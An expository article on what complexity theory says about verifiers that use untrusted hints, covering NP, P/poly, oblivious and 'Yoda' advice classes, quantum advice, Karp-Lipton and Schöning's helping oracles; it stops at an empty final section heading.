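# What complexity theory says about verifiers given untrusted advice

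## What it means to use a hint from a source you do not trust

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, mainly time and memory. Part of the field studies computation with untrusted help. A computer with limited resources has to answer a question, and a second party, usually much more powerful, sends it a message about the answer that may be a lie. Theorists ask which problems the computer can solve with this help, and how much influence the second party gains over the outcome.

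Suppose you want to write 8051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. You could divide it by each prime in order, and you would find the first divisor, 83, on the 23rd try. If someone gives you the hint "83 × 97", you can confirm it with one multiplication, no matter who they are or why they gave it. If the hint is "81 × 99", the same multiplication gives 8019, which shows that the hint is wrong. You have wasted one multiplication, and you can still find the answer by dividing by primes.

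The hint saves little work at four digits, but it saves more as the number grows. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the grade-school method takes about n² steps, according to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011). The fastest known method of factoring an n-digit number takes about 2^(∛n) steps, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

### Verifiers, provers and what each can count on

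The verifier is the party that has to decide. Its time, memory or access to data is limited, but we assume it carries out its own checks correctly. The prover is the source of help. A hint is a message from the prover that may depend on the particular input, as the slip for 8051 did. A witness is a hint that passes the verifier's check and so establishes a yes-answer. Advice, in the technical sense, is a message that depends only on the length of the input, so the same string has to work for every input of that length.

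Distrust of the prover is built into the subject. As Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, points out, a verifier that trusted its prover would need no proof at all. What the verifier needs instead is a checking procedure with two properties. The textbook version, in Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, allows the verifier to toss coins and reads as follows, for a yes/no question about an input x:

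- Completeness: if the true answer is yes, some prover gets the verifier to accept x with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the true answer is no, every prover, whatever it sends, gets the verifier to accept x with probability at most 1/3.

The words "some" and "every" matter more than the fractions. Completeness requires only that one honest prover exist, while soundness must hold against every prover, including those with unlimited computing power. In the factoring example, the two probabilities are 1 and 0 because multiplication is deterministic.

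### The classes, and what counts as a gain

A complexity class is a collection of problems, here yes/no problems, that some fixed budget of resources is enough to handle. Budgets depend on n, the length of the input. Polynomial time means a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, and theorists treat it as a stand-in for "feasible". Exponential time means 2 raised to such a power. Seven classes come up constantly:

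- P contains the problems that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers all have a witness that a verifier can check in polynomial time.
- coNP is the mirror image of NP: its no-answers all have such a witness.
- BPP contains the problems that a coin-tossing algorithm solves in polynomial time, with a chance of error of at most 1/3 on every input.
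- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.
- NEXP is the exponential version of NP: a verifier with exponential time can check its witnesses, which may themselves be exponentially long.

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXP, and EXP in NEXP. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP and that NP is smaller than NEXP, but they have not proved that any two neighboring classes in the chain are different.

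A hint gives a verifier a strict gain when the verifier can use it to decide some problem that it provably cannot decide alone. NP is the class of problems a polynomial-time verifier can decide with a hint, and P is the class it can decide alone, so a hint gives that verifier a strict gain if and only if P differs from NP. Nearly everyone in the field believes that the two differ, but nobody has a proof. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on 3 December 2026 that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". As Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse*, the wave of AI-generated theorems in October 2026 left open even the more modest question of whether P equals BPP.

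The word "provably" matters because even a widespread belief about hardness can be wrong. Since 1999 many researchers had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT (a standard NP problem about logical formulas) takes time 2 to the power cn for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released an algorithm that beats this bound for every c, refuting the hypothesis. The new running time is still very far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open, Fortnow explains. Factoring has not been proved hard either. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed a new and valid discovery against encryption algorithms in current use. The agency did not identify the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discovery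 affects factoring. For much weaker verifiers, the gain from a hint has been proved.

One way to prove that a hint helps is to put the data behind an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. *Quantum Versus Classical Proofs and Advice* (Aaronson and Kuperberg, 2007) describes an oracle as a model of a subroutine that an algorithm can call without understanding its internal structure. The box might stand for a database or a human judge, and algorithms that use it are usually measured by how many questions they ask. Suppose the box holds a million sealed records, and the verifier must determine whether any of them has a red mark. Without a hint, it may have to open all million to be sure. If a prover identifies a marked record, the verifier only has to open that one.

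### Why yes is easier to prove than no

If none of the million records has a mark, though, there is no number for the prover to send. The same lopsidedness shows up in problems with no black box in them. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not-x or y) and (x or not-y),

where x and y can each be true or false. It is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes the whole formula true, and "x true, y true" is a witness that anyone can check by substitution. Add a fourth clause, (not-x or not-y), and no choice works any more. The plain way to show this is to go through all four combinations and watch each one fail. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and neither prover nor verifier could write out the list.

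Some unsatisfiable formulas, such as one that demands both x and not-x, have short refutations. Nobody knows of a kind of short proof that works for all of them, and Arora and Barak report that theorists do not believe one exists. Unsatisfiability is among the hardest problems in coNP, so a short, checkable proof for every unsatisfiable formula would make NP and coNP the same class.

For some problems, a hint can prove a no as well as a yes. The hint "83 × 97" also proves that 8051 has no factor between 2 and 80, because a verifier can quickly confirm that both numbers are prime, and a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. For other problems, such as showing that a formula is unsatisfiable, a written hint appears not to be enough. A verifier that asks random questions can do better if a small chance of error is acceptable.

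### Shrinking the error, and how retries undo it

Arora and Barak illustrate such a verifier with a taste test. Marla claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours each drink into an unmarked cup, choosing at random which goes on the left. She then tastes both and says which is which. Someone who cannot taste the difference will still be right half the time, so one round is weak evidence. The chance of guessing correctly 50 times in a row is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

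If a check misses a cheat half the time, k independent checks all miss it with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which for twenty checks is 1 in 1,048,576. A verifier that can also wrongly reject true claims cannot require every check to pass, so it runs the whole procedure many times and takes the majority result. Starting from the 2/3 and 1/3 in the definition, about 250 runs bring the probability of either kind of error below one in a million, so the exact fractions hardly matter.

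That calculation relies on two unstated conditions, one of which is that the checks are independent. A proofreader who misses a mistake on the first reading is likely to miss it on the second, so twenty readings by the same person are far from equivalent to twenty independent checks.

The other condition is that the cheat gets only one try. If it can start again with fresh random questions after each failure, its chance of passing twenty checks at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)ᴺ. That passes one half at around 727,000 attempts and reaches 61% at a million. To compensate, the designer has to know that the retries are happening, but needs few extra checks, because each independent one offsets a doubling in the number of attempts. With forty checks, the chance of at least one success in a million attempts falls to about one in a million.

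The Fiat-Shamir transformation is a standard way to turn a conversation between a prover and a verifier into a single written proof. It replaces the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function, a public scrambling procedure that the prover can run itself. A forger can then make as many failed attempts as it likes without the verifier seeing them. *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, by Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, describes this problem in deployed software libraries for splitting a signing key among several parties. The designers had found 128 repetitions of a simple check too slow, so they used one question from a very large range instead, which gave less protection than they expected. The useful attack still worked only about once in 2³² (roughly four billion) attempts, which makes it nearly hopeless against a live verifier, because the first failure exposes the attacker. With a hash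 function in place of the live verifier, the attacker could keep restarting until a forgery succeeded, and then recover the key.

### Three ways to influence a verifier

Soundness limits how often a prover can get a falsehood accepted, but not everything else the prover might do. A manipulation channel is any way a prover can influence the verifier beyond making a correct answer available. These channels take three forms.

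The familiar error is false acceptance, in which the verifier accepts a false claim. A verifier that checks a claimed factorisation of 8051 by looking only at last digits would accept "81 × 91", because 1 × 1 ends in 1, although the true product is 7371.

A prover can also choose among correct answers. If a verifier asks for a route between two towns that is shorter than ten kilometres, and eight routes qualify, the prover can send the one that passes its own shop. The answer is correct and passes every check, but the prover's choice among the eight routes, which amounts to three bits of information, determines where the verifier goes. Demanding the shortest route would narrow the choice, but the verifier would then need proof that no shorter route exists, which can be harder to provide than a route under ten kilometres.

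An untrusted prover can also withhold help. If it could have sent "83 × 97" but sends nothing, or sends rubbish, the verifier may run out of time without learning whether 8051 is prime. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that a helpful prover could succeed, and this prover may not want to help. The harm depends on how the verifier treats silence. If it reports "don't know", it has lost only time. If it takes silence to mean that 8051 is prime, the prover has led it to a false conclusion without making a false statement. A prover that helps on some questions and stays silent on others also chooses which ones the verifier settles.

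*The Learnability of Quantum States* (Aaronson, 2006) gives a definition under which withholding an answer is the only harm an untrusted prover can do. The verifier receives a string meant to help with every input of a given length. With the right string, it answers all of those inputs correctly. With any other string, it either answers correctly or outputs "don't know" on each input. A malicious prover can therefore make the verifier give up, but it cannot cause a wrong answer. It also cannot choose among right answers, because each input has only one.

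### Four ways in which help varies

The most basic difference between hints is whether the verifier can trust the source. If a trusted message may also depend on the input, the problem becomes trivial, because the source can just send the one-bit answer. Theorists therefore restrict trusted help. In the usual setting, which *Quantum Proofs* (Vidick and Watrous, 2016) describes for both quantum and classical messages, trusted advice may depend only on the input's length. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits and only polynomially many bits of advice, so the advice cannot list every answer. At n = 100, for example, perhaps ten thousand bits would have to serve about 10³⁰ inputs. Aaronson and Kuperberg note that advice has the advantage of trust, while a proof has the advantage that the prover can tailor it to the input.

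Help may also be both untrusted and the same for all inputs of a given length, like the string in Aaronson's definition. He named the class YP, for "Yoda polynomial-time", after the *Star Wars* sage whose messages are highly generic.

The remaining differences concern the form of the exchange. A prover may send one fixed message, or the verifier may question it and choose later questions based on earlier answers. There may also be several provers. The verifier can keep them apart and compare their answers, or have two provers with opposed interests debate each other.

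| Form of help | Trusted | May depend on | Exchange | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice | yes | input length only | one message | one |
| Untrusted advice (YP) | no | input length only | one message | one |
| Witness for an NP problem | no | the input | one message | one |
| Interactive proof | no | the input | conversation | one |
| Debate | no | the input | conversation | two, opposed |

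*A note on input-oblivious unambiguous hierarchies* (2026) lists another combination, from Goldreich and Meir, in which the verifier, given only the input's length, questions an untrusted prover and later applies what it learned to the input itself.

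## Advice fixed in advance for every input of a given length

P/poly is the class of yes/no problems that a polynomial-time machine can decide with trusted advice of polynomial length. With the right advice string for length n, the machine answers correctly on every input of n bits. With any other string, its answers may be wrong. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that takes inputs of one length. Equivalently, a problem is in P/poly exactly when some polynomial-size circuit decides it at each length, because the advice can describe the circuit.

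The advice doesn't have to be computable, so P/poly contains problems that no algorithm can solve. All computer programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every n, whether program n eventually stops. The question about program n can be written as a string of n ones. This makes the problem unary, meaning that all its yes-instances are strings of ones. Each length has only one such string, so a single bit of advice is enough, set to 1 if program n stops and 0 if it runs forever. The machine checks that its input is all ones and, if so, outputs the advice bit.

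Even a trusted advice string of nᶜ bits can pick out at most 2^(nᶜ) yes/no functions, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions on n-bit inputs, so most of them cannot be computed this way.

### Advice that the verifier has to check

If the source of that bit is untrusted, it can send 1 for a program that runs forever, and running the program will never refute the claim that it halts. A cleverer check would not help, because a verifier that no string can fool would let a computer decide the problem without a prover. The computer would run the verifier on every string of the allowed length and answer yes if the verifier accepts any of them. This takes exponential time but always finishes, so no undecidable problem has advice that can be checked this way.

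Goldreich and Meir (2014), in *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly*, compare ways of restricting the advice. If a machine must be able to compute it in polynomial time, the class shrinks to P, since the verifier could then compute the advice itself. If the verifier only has to be able to check it, one result is the class ONP, for "oblivious NP", which Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams defined in 2009. A problem is in ONP if some polynomial-time verifier meets two conditions:

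- Completeness: for each n there is a polynomially long string that makes the verifier accept every yes-instance of length n.
- Soundness: if x is a no-instance, the verifier rejects x whatever string it receives.

Goldreich and Meir call the string in the completeness condition a universal witness. The honest prover must choose it knowing only the input length n. Soundness must hold even if a cheating prover sees the input before choosing its string.

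For some problems a universal witness is easy to build. Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich (2025), in *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*, give the example of colouring an n-by-m grid with c colours so that no square has four corners of the same colour. The input is n, m and c, each written as a run of ones, with a zero between runs. At length 20 there are 18 ones to divide among three positive numbers, so there are only 136 possible inputs. The prover can send a valid colouring for each input that has one, and the verifier looks for a colouring that fits its own input. The same method works for any NP problem that is sparse, meaning it has only polynomially many yes-instances of each length. Gajulapalli and colleagues note that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for grid colouring, even a randomised one.

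A string of coin tosses can also be a universal witness. Suppose a randomised algorithm never accepts a no-instance and rejects each yes-instance of length n with probability below 2⁻ⁿ. There are at most 2ⁿ such yes-instances, so the probability that a random string makes the algorithm reject at least one of them is below 1. Some string therefore makes it accept them all, and the prover can send that string. A badly chosen string can make the algorithm reject yes-instances, but cannot make it accept a no-instance.

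### One circuit as a witness for every formula

A universal witness for the satisfiability problem, SAT, cannot list satisfying assignments for all the yes-instances, because it would have to compress exponentially many assignments into a polynomially long string. Karp and Lipton's 1980 theorem rests on the observation that a small circuit for SAT, if one exists, achieves this compression, and that the verifier need not trust the circuit.

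Say the prover sends a circuit that supposedly tells satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. The verifier uses it on a formula as follows:

1. Run the circuit on the formula. If the output is "unsatisfiable", reject.
2. Set the first variable to true, simplify, pad the result to the length the circuit expects, and run the circuit again. If the output is "satisfiable", keep that value. Otherwise set the variable to false.
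3. Treat each remaining variable in the same way.
4. Substitute the finished assignment into the original formula, and accept only if it makes the formula true.

This takes m + 1 runs of the circuit for a formula with m variables. Given the formula (x or y) and (not-x or y) and (x or not-y), a correct circuit leads to "x true, y true", which satisfies it. Adding the clause (not-x or not-y) makes the formula unsatisfiable. A forged circuit that always outputs "satisfiable" still leads to the same two values, but they fail the added clause, so the verifier rejects.

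A forged circuit can still make the verifier reject a true claim by outputting "unsatisfiable" at step 1 for a satisfiable formula. It can also influence which satisfying assignment the search finds. For the formula (x or y), a correct circuit leads to "x true, y true", whereas a circuit that wrongly outputs "unsatisfiable" after x is set to true leads to "x false, y true". Both assignments pass the check, so the verifier doesn't detect the circuit's error.

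This procedure is most of the proof that ONP = NP if and only if NP lies in P/poly. Goldreich and Meir credit the theorem to Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams.

Every ONP problem is in P/poly because a universal witness can serve as trusted advice. Given that witness, the verifier accepts exactly the yes-instances. If ONP = NP, then every NP problem is also in P/poly.

Suppose NP is contained in P/poly. Then SAT has small circuits, and the procedure above turns them into universal witnesses, so SAT is in ONP. Every other NP problem reduces to SAT in polynomial time. Inputs of one length may become formulas of several lengths, but the prover can send one circuit for each of those lengths, so all of NP is in ONP.

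The argument does not show that every problem in both NP and P/poly is in ONP, and Goldreich and Meir leave that question open. A circuit that decides a problem may not help find witnesses. For example, fast tests can establish that 8051 is composite without finding its factors, 83 and 97. This difficulty does not arise for SAT, because fixing a variable in a formula leaves another SAT question, which the same kind of circuit can answer.

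The verifier can avoid this obstacle by questioning the prover before seeing the input, as in Goldreich and Meir's interactive setting. The prover sends a circuit for the problem and then proves that the circuit is correct on every input of length n. Goldreich and Meir show that this setting handles exactly the problems that are in both PSPACE and P/poly.

### Why small circuits for SAT would collapse the hierarchy

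NP questions are about whether something exists. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate "there is" and "for every" over polynomially long strings and end with a polynomial-time check. For example, "Is there a circuit with at most 50 gates that agrees with this one on every input?" is a second-level question because it has one "there is" followed by one "for every". Theorists generally expect each level to contain problems that the level below does not.

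Karp and Lipton proved that if SAT has polynomial-size circuits, the whole hierarchy collapses to its second level. Take a statement about an input x that starts with the other quantifier:

For every y there is a z such that R(x, y, z) holds.

Here R is a polynomial-time check. For a fixed x and y, the search for z is an NP problem, so it translates into a SAT formula. If SAT has small circuits, the search procedure also fits into a small circuit, C, which finds a suitable z whenever one exists. The statement is therefore equivalent to this one:

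There is a circuit C such that, for every y, R(x, y, C(x, y)) holds.

If the first statement is true, a correct search circuit makes the second true. If the second is true, C produces a valid z for every y, so the first is true too. We don't need to trust C, whatever its source, because R checks each z it produces.

The rewriting replaces "for every, there is" with "there is, for every". Applying it to the last two quantifiers of a third-level statement turns "there is, for every, there is" into "there is, there is, for every". The two adjacent "there is" quantifiers then merge into one, leaving a second-level statement. Repeating the step reduces every higher level to the second level too.

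Gajulapalli and colleagues recount that later work strengthened the collapse, first to smaller classes such as S₂P, where two provers argue against each other, and then to O₂P, where each prover must use one message for all inputs of a given length. Most theorists take the theorem as evidence that SAT has no small circuits, and therefore that ONP is smaller than NP. Proving that SAT has no small circuits would be at least as hard as proving that P differs from NP, because P lies inside P/poly.

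### When the verifier may answer "don't know"

When an ONP verifier rejects, the input may be a no-instance, or the advice string may be useless. The class YP removes this ambiguity by adding a third output, "don't know". *A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice*, by Aaronson and Drucker, defines YP formally with two polynomial-time algorithms, one that tests the string and one that uses it. For each input length, some string passes the test on every input of that length. Whenever any string passes on an input x, the second algorithm gives the right answer for x.

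YP consists of the problems that are in ONP and whose complements (the same problems with yes and no exchanged) are also in ONP. This is because the prover can send one universal witness for the yes-instances and another for the no-instances. The verifier tries both and outputs "don't know" if neither works.

The test in YP may depend on x, so a string can pass on some inputs and fail on others. Aaronson and Drucker also define YP\*, where the test depends only on the string. A string that passes gives the right answer for every input of that length, so a prover can't withhold the answer for one input without withholding the answers for all of them.

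### Quantum advice

Describing the state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, generally takes about 2ⁿ numbers. A measurement reveals little of that information and usually disturbs the state. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. BQP/qpoly is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve under the same limits when it is also given a trusted advice state of polynomially many qubits, with one state for each input length.

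The untrusted version is YQP. The verifier tests the state and then computes its answer from whatever the test leaves behind. Aaronson and Drucker require the following:

- For each length, some state passes the test with probability at least 9/10 on every input.
- If a state passes with probability at least 1/10 on an input, then the answer for that input, given that the state has passed, is right with probability at least 9/10.

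The probability that a state both passes the test and produces a wrong answer is therefore at most 1/10. This is immediate for states that pass with probability below 1/10, and the second condition guarantees it for all others. In YQP\*, as in YP\*, the test does not depend on the input.

| Class | Errors the definition rules out | What a dishonest prover can still do |
|---|---|---|
| P/poly | none, if the string is wrong | cause any wrong answer |
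| ONP | accepting a no-instance | make the verifier reject yes-instances |
| YP | every wrong answer | leave chosen inputs undecided |
| YP\* | every wrong answer | leave a whole input length undecided |
| YQP | wrong answers with probability above 1/10 | leave inputs undecided, or cause an occasional error |

An earlier definition of YQP gave the verifier one copy of the state to test and a separate copy to use. Aaronson and Drucker had to abandon it because a prover could send an equal mixture of a good state and a useless one. The mixture would pass the test about half the time, but the separate copy would still be useless half the time, so the answer could not be reliable. When the verifier uses the same state that it tested, passing the test filters out most of the useless part.

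The main theorem of "A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice" is that trusted quantum advice has the same power as untrusted quantum advice combined with trusted classical advice. In notation, BQP/qpoly = YQP/poly, where "/poly" denotes the trusted classical string. It is easy to show that trusted quantum advice is at least as powerful, because a trusted quantum state can carry both parts. For the converse, the classical string has to let the verifier recognise a good quantum state.

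### How a short answer key can certify a quantum state

In the simplified case where every candidate state gives a definite yes or no on every input, each state defines a function from inputs to answers. Let S be the set of all these functions, and let f be the correct one. S has at most 2 to a polynomial power members, which suggests using the trusted string to list a few test inputs with their correct answers, chosen so that f is the only function in S that fits them all.

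Sometimes no short key exists. Suppose f outputs no on every input, and S also contains, for each input y, a function that outputs yes only on y. A key for f must then cover all 2ⁿ inputs, because a key that omits y doesn't rule out the function for y. But each of those other functions has a key with a single entry, "yes on y". The majority vote of any three of them equals f, because at most one of the three outputs yes on any given input.

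Aaronson and Drucker prove that this always works. Any f in S is the majority vote of some number of functions proportional to n, each of which has a key of length proportional to log |S|. The proof starts by finding one such function that is right on at least 90% of inputs, under any chosen way of drawing inputs at random:

1. Put about 6.6 × log₂ |S| suitably drawn inputs on the key, with f's answers. This is enough to exclude every function that disagrees with f on more than 10% of inputs.
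2. While more than one function remains, add an input on which the remaining ones disagree, with whichever answer leaves fewer of them. The number at least halves each time, so this takes at most log₂ |S| steps.

The function left at the end may not be f, but it passed the first step, so it is wrong at most 10% of the time. The minimax theorem then gives a single distribution over such functions such that, on each input, a function drawn from it is right with probability at least 90%. If the verifier takes the majority vote of enough independently drawn functions, the chance that the majority is wrong on any one input falls below 2⁻ⁿ. Some fixed set of functions therefore has a majority that is right on all 2ⁿ inputs, and the keys of those functions become the trusted string.

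Real quantum states give answers only with certain probabilities, so the full proof uses averages where this version uses votes. Testing also damages a state, so the prover sends many blocks of qubits. The verifier picks one block at random, tests every block before it, and uses the chosen block untested. A prover who sends many bad blocks will probably fail a test. If only a few are bad, the verifier probably won't pick one of them.

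The theorem also holds for YQP\*/poly, which helped repair an older result. In 2006 Aaronson claimed that if quantum computers with quantum advice could solve every problem in PP, the counting hierarchy would collapse. PP is the class of problems for which a coin-tossing algorithm accepts yes-instances with probability at least 1/2 and no-instances with probability below 1/2, however small the difference. The counting hierarchy consists of PP, PP with a PP oracle, and so on. The proof required a machine to write its advice into an oracle query, but oracle queries are classical strings, which cannot hold a general quantum state.

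Yirka (2025), in *Even Quantum Advice is Unlikely to Solve PP*, corrected the proof by showing that an oracle for YQP\* problems adds nothing to PP. The idea is to give the verifier a completely random state and consider how often it answers yes when the state passes the test. Random states may pass extremely rarely, but PP can compare even tiny probabilities. The corrected proof also needs the passing probability to depend only on n, which it does because the test ignores the input.

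Yirka also had to remove the trusted classical string, and does so for the permanent, a matrix function as hard to compute as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. An untrusted prover sends the circuit, the classical string and copies of the quantum state. The verifier then runs a known interactive proof for the permanent, using what was sent to compute the prover's answers. If the proof succeeds, the circuit with this advice probably works on most matrices, and a standard correction method extends it to all of them. Yirka concludes that the counting hierarchy would collapse to YQP\*, which is stronger than Aaronson's original claim. The repair also restores the unconditional theorem that, for every fixed k, some problem in PP has no quantum circuits of size nᵏ, even with quantum advice.

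### Advisers with limited power

P/poly places no limit on who produces the advice. Marshall, Gyurik and Dunjko (2024), in *On Bounded Advice Classes*, study trusted advice from a computer with limited power. Their examples include an attacker who does one huge computation so that breaking an encryption scheme afterwards takes little computation, and a training run that uses a lot of computation to produce a small set of weights for a machine-learning model. A version of this work also appears in Marshall's Leiden doctoral thesis, *Separating quantum and classical computing* (2025).

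In one definition, the adviser is a polynomial-time machine with an oracle for some class B. It receives only the input length n and writes the advice for that length. If B contains only decidable problems, such advice cannot make an undecidable problem solvable, because a machine with the same oracle could compute the advice and then the answer. The benefit is that the advice is computed once and reused for every input of that length.

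Marshall and colleagues show that the advice lets a polynomial-time machine solve problems it couldn't solve alone exactly when the adviser can decide some unary problem outside P. Each bit of the advice answers a yes/no question that can be labeled with a single number, so a unary problem can encode all the bits. Conversely, n bits of advice can hold the answers to a unary problem for all lengths up to n.

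If B is EXP, the gain is certain. Some problems can be solved in time 2 to the power n³ but not in time 2 to the power n². Such a problem becomes unary if each input is read as a binary number and replaced by that many ones. An exponential-time adviser can still decide the unary problem, but no polynomial-time machine can.

For an NP oracle, both the paper and the thesis state that the advice helps P if and only if EXP differs from EXP with an NP oracle. Their argument does not fully support this equivalence. A number m has about k = log₂ m binary digits, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time on a string of m ones takes time 2^(ck) for some constant c. EXP also allows times such as 2^(k²), which is m^(log₂ m) and grows faster than any polynomial in m.

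The comparison should use the class E, which allows only time 2 to the power cn. Tantau (2007), in *Generalizations of the Hartmanis–Immerman–Sewelson Theorem*, proves that a polynomial-time machine with an NP oracle can decide some unary problem outside P exactly when E differs from E with an NP oracle. This is the correct condition for useful advice. The published condition, that EXP differs from EXP with an NP oracle, implies it and is therefore sufficient, but the argument does not show that the published condition is necessary.

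The slip probably comes from older terminology. Hartmanis, Immerman and Sewelson (1985), in *Sparse Sets in NP-P*, use the name EXPTIME for what is now called E, and note that their method requires the constant in the exponent to multiply n, as it does in E. The published condition for advisers with a PSPACE oracle, that EXP differs from exponential space, needs the same correction.

Unary problems also give a condition under which untrusted advice helps. Goldreich and Meir show that if E differs from NE, the version of E in which a verifier checks witnesses, then ONP is larger than P. In that case some unary NP problem lies outside P. This problem has at most one yes-instance of each length, so the ordinary witness for that instance is universal.

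## Hints that can save time but cannot change the answer

A YP verifier that receives a useless string outputs "don't know". It could instead ignore the string and solve the problem more slowly. Its answer would then be right whatever the prover sent, and the prover could affect only how long the verifier took.

Uwe Schöning developed this idea in the mid-1980s. According to *Relativized Helping Operators* (Cintioli, 2005), he had in mind a machine that consults a human operator as it works. A good operator should speed the machine up, but a mistaken operator, or a replacement with different intuitions, should not change its output.

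A robust machine is a deterministic algorithm that can ask an oracle yes/no questions, always halts, and reaches the same final answer however the oracle replies. An oracle helps the machine if, with that oracle, the machine finishes in polynomial time on every input.

Suppose a robust machine must decide whether 8051 has a divisor between 2 and 80. It can ask an oracle for the prime factorisation of 8051, one binary digit at a time. If the replies give 83 × 97, the machine checks that the product is 8051 and that both factors are prime, then answers no. If the replies fail these checks, it divides 8051 by each of the 22 primes below 80 and still answers no.

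### Which problems an oracle can help with

Schöning proved that an oracle can help in this way with exactly the problems in NP ∩ coNP, where both answers have short witnesses.

For any such problem, let p be the length of the witnesses. The machine works as follows:

1. Build a candidate witness for yes, bit by bit, by asking the oracle whether some witness for yes starts with the bits found so far followed by a 1.
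2. Build a candidate witness for no in the same way.
3. Check both candidates. If one passes, give the answer it proves.
4. If both fail, try all 2ᵖ strings of p bits until one passes as a witness for yes or for no.

With an honest oracle, the machine finishes at step 3 after 2p questions. A dishonest oracle can't make it give a wrong answer there, because a false answer has no witness. Step 4 always ends because the true answer has a witness.

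Conversely, an oracle can help only with problems in both NP and coNP. Suppose a robust machine M solves some problem, and one particular oracle makes it halt within q(n) steps. M can make at most q(n) queries in that time, so the list of the oracle's replies is short enough to serve as a witness. A verifier simulates M for q(n) steps, taking the replies from the list and checking that repeated queries get the same reply. It accepts if the simulation ends in yes. A forged list cannot produce a false yes, because any consistent list of replies matches some oracle, and M reaches the same answer with every oracle. The problem is therefore in NP. A simulation that ends in no proves a no-instance in the same way, so the problem is also in coNP.

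In 1987 Ker-I Ko relaxed the requirement so that the oracle has to speed up the machine only when the answer is yes. The same argument, using witnesses only for yes answers, shows that the problems an oracle can help with in this way are exactly those in NP. Cintioli and Silvestri (1997) point out in *Revisiting a result of Ko* that full help with a problem amounts to one-sided help with both the problem and its complement.

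If a formula with 100 variables is satisfiable, an oracle can lead the machine straight to a satisfying assignment. If it is unsatisfiable, the machine has to try all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, even with an honest oracle, which takes about 40 trillion years at a billion assignments a second.

Cintioli notes that both theorems relativise, meaning they remain true when every party can also consult the same oracle. The check on a witness could therefore include questions to a database, or to a person whose judgement everyone accepts, and the proofs would still hold without changes.

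### Only delay, but possibly a lot of it

A robust machine never accepts a false claim, and a yes/no question has only one correct answer, so the prover can affect only how long the machine takes. If the hint is bad, the machine wastes time on one failed check and is then no worse off than it would have been alone.

The guarantee that a hint cannot change the answer is less comforting when the slow method is infeasible. Trial division of a 300-digit number can require more divisions than any computer will ever do, so the delay amounts to withholding the answer, and a verifier with a deadline must again be allowed to output "don't know". The guarantee also covers only the yes-or-no answer. If the verifier goes on to use the witness, the prover may still have chosen which witness the verifier gets.

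The other drawback is that few problems qualify. Cintioli and Silvestri call the part of NP ∩ coNP outside P "quite narrow and little known". Satisfiability is not in it unless NP = coNP. Nobody has proved that this part contains any problems at all, so nobody has proved that these hints make any more problems solvable in polynomial time.

An NP oracle is always powerful enough to serve as the honest oracle, because whether some witness starts with given bits is itself an NP question. A weaker oracle is enough if each input has only one witness for its true answer, as in factorisation when the prover must list the primes in increasing order. The machine can then query the oracle for the next digit of the only valid list, and answering that is no harder than the kind of problem it started with.

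When an input has two witnesses, the helper's replies must all describe the same one, and choosing one may be harder than checking either. Cintioli and Silvestri construct a shared oracle relative to which helpers from NP ∩ coNP cannot help with some problems that have at most two witnesses per input.

### Randomised machines, and provers that know very little

In *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, Arvind, Kobler and Schuler use a version in which the machine may toss coins and make occasional errors, but always runs in polynomial time. On a yes-instance, it accepts with probability at least 3/4 when it has the helping oracle. On a no-instance, it accepts with probability below 1/4 whatever oracle it has. The machine has no slow search to fall back on, so a bad oracle can now make it reject a yes-instance.

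Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved in 1988 that machines of this kind decide exactly the problems that have multi-prover interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions several provers who cannot talk to each other. An oracle is a fixed table of replies, whereas a single prover can change its replies depending on earlier questions. A second prover prevents this, because the verifier can use it to test whether the first prover's replies depend on those questions.

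Arvind and colleagues ask how much the honest prover needs to know. If a polynomial-size circuit can compute the prover's replies, the prover can send the circuit and the verifier can query it instead of holding a conversation. Such provers can help with any sparse NP problem, such as grid colouring. Proving that they add nothing to BPP would therefore show that randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NE in time 2^(cn), which would be a major result.

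A verifier can do without a prover that has far less information. Suppose 20 bits determine every reply that the honest prover could give. The verifier can try all 1,048,576 settings of those bits, run the protocol against the prover each setting defines, and accept if any run accepts. If each run repeats the protocol enough times to bring its error below 2⁻⁴⁰, the chance that any run accepts a false claim is below one in a million.

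In general, c × log₂ n bits have nᶜ settings, a polynomial number. Arvind and colleagues conclude that a prover whose replies follow from logarithmically many bits gives a BPP verifier nothing it could not get alone. They prove the same for oracles that reply no to all but at most k of the questions of length between n and 2ⁿ. That proof takes more work because there are so many possible oracles that one could succeed by accident, so the verifier has to rerun the protocol with new random bits on any candidate that succeeds once.

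### Checking a program through its answers

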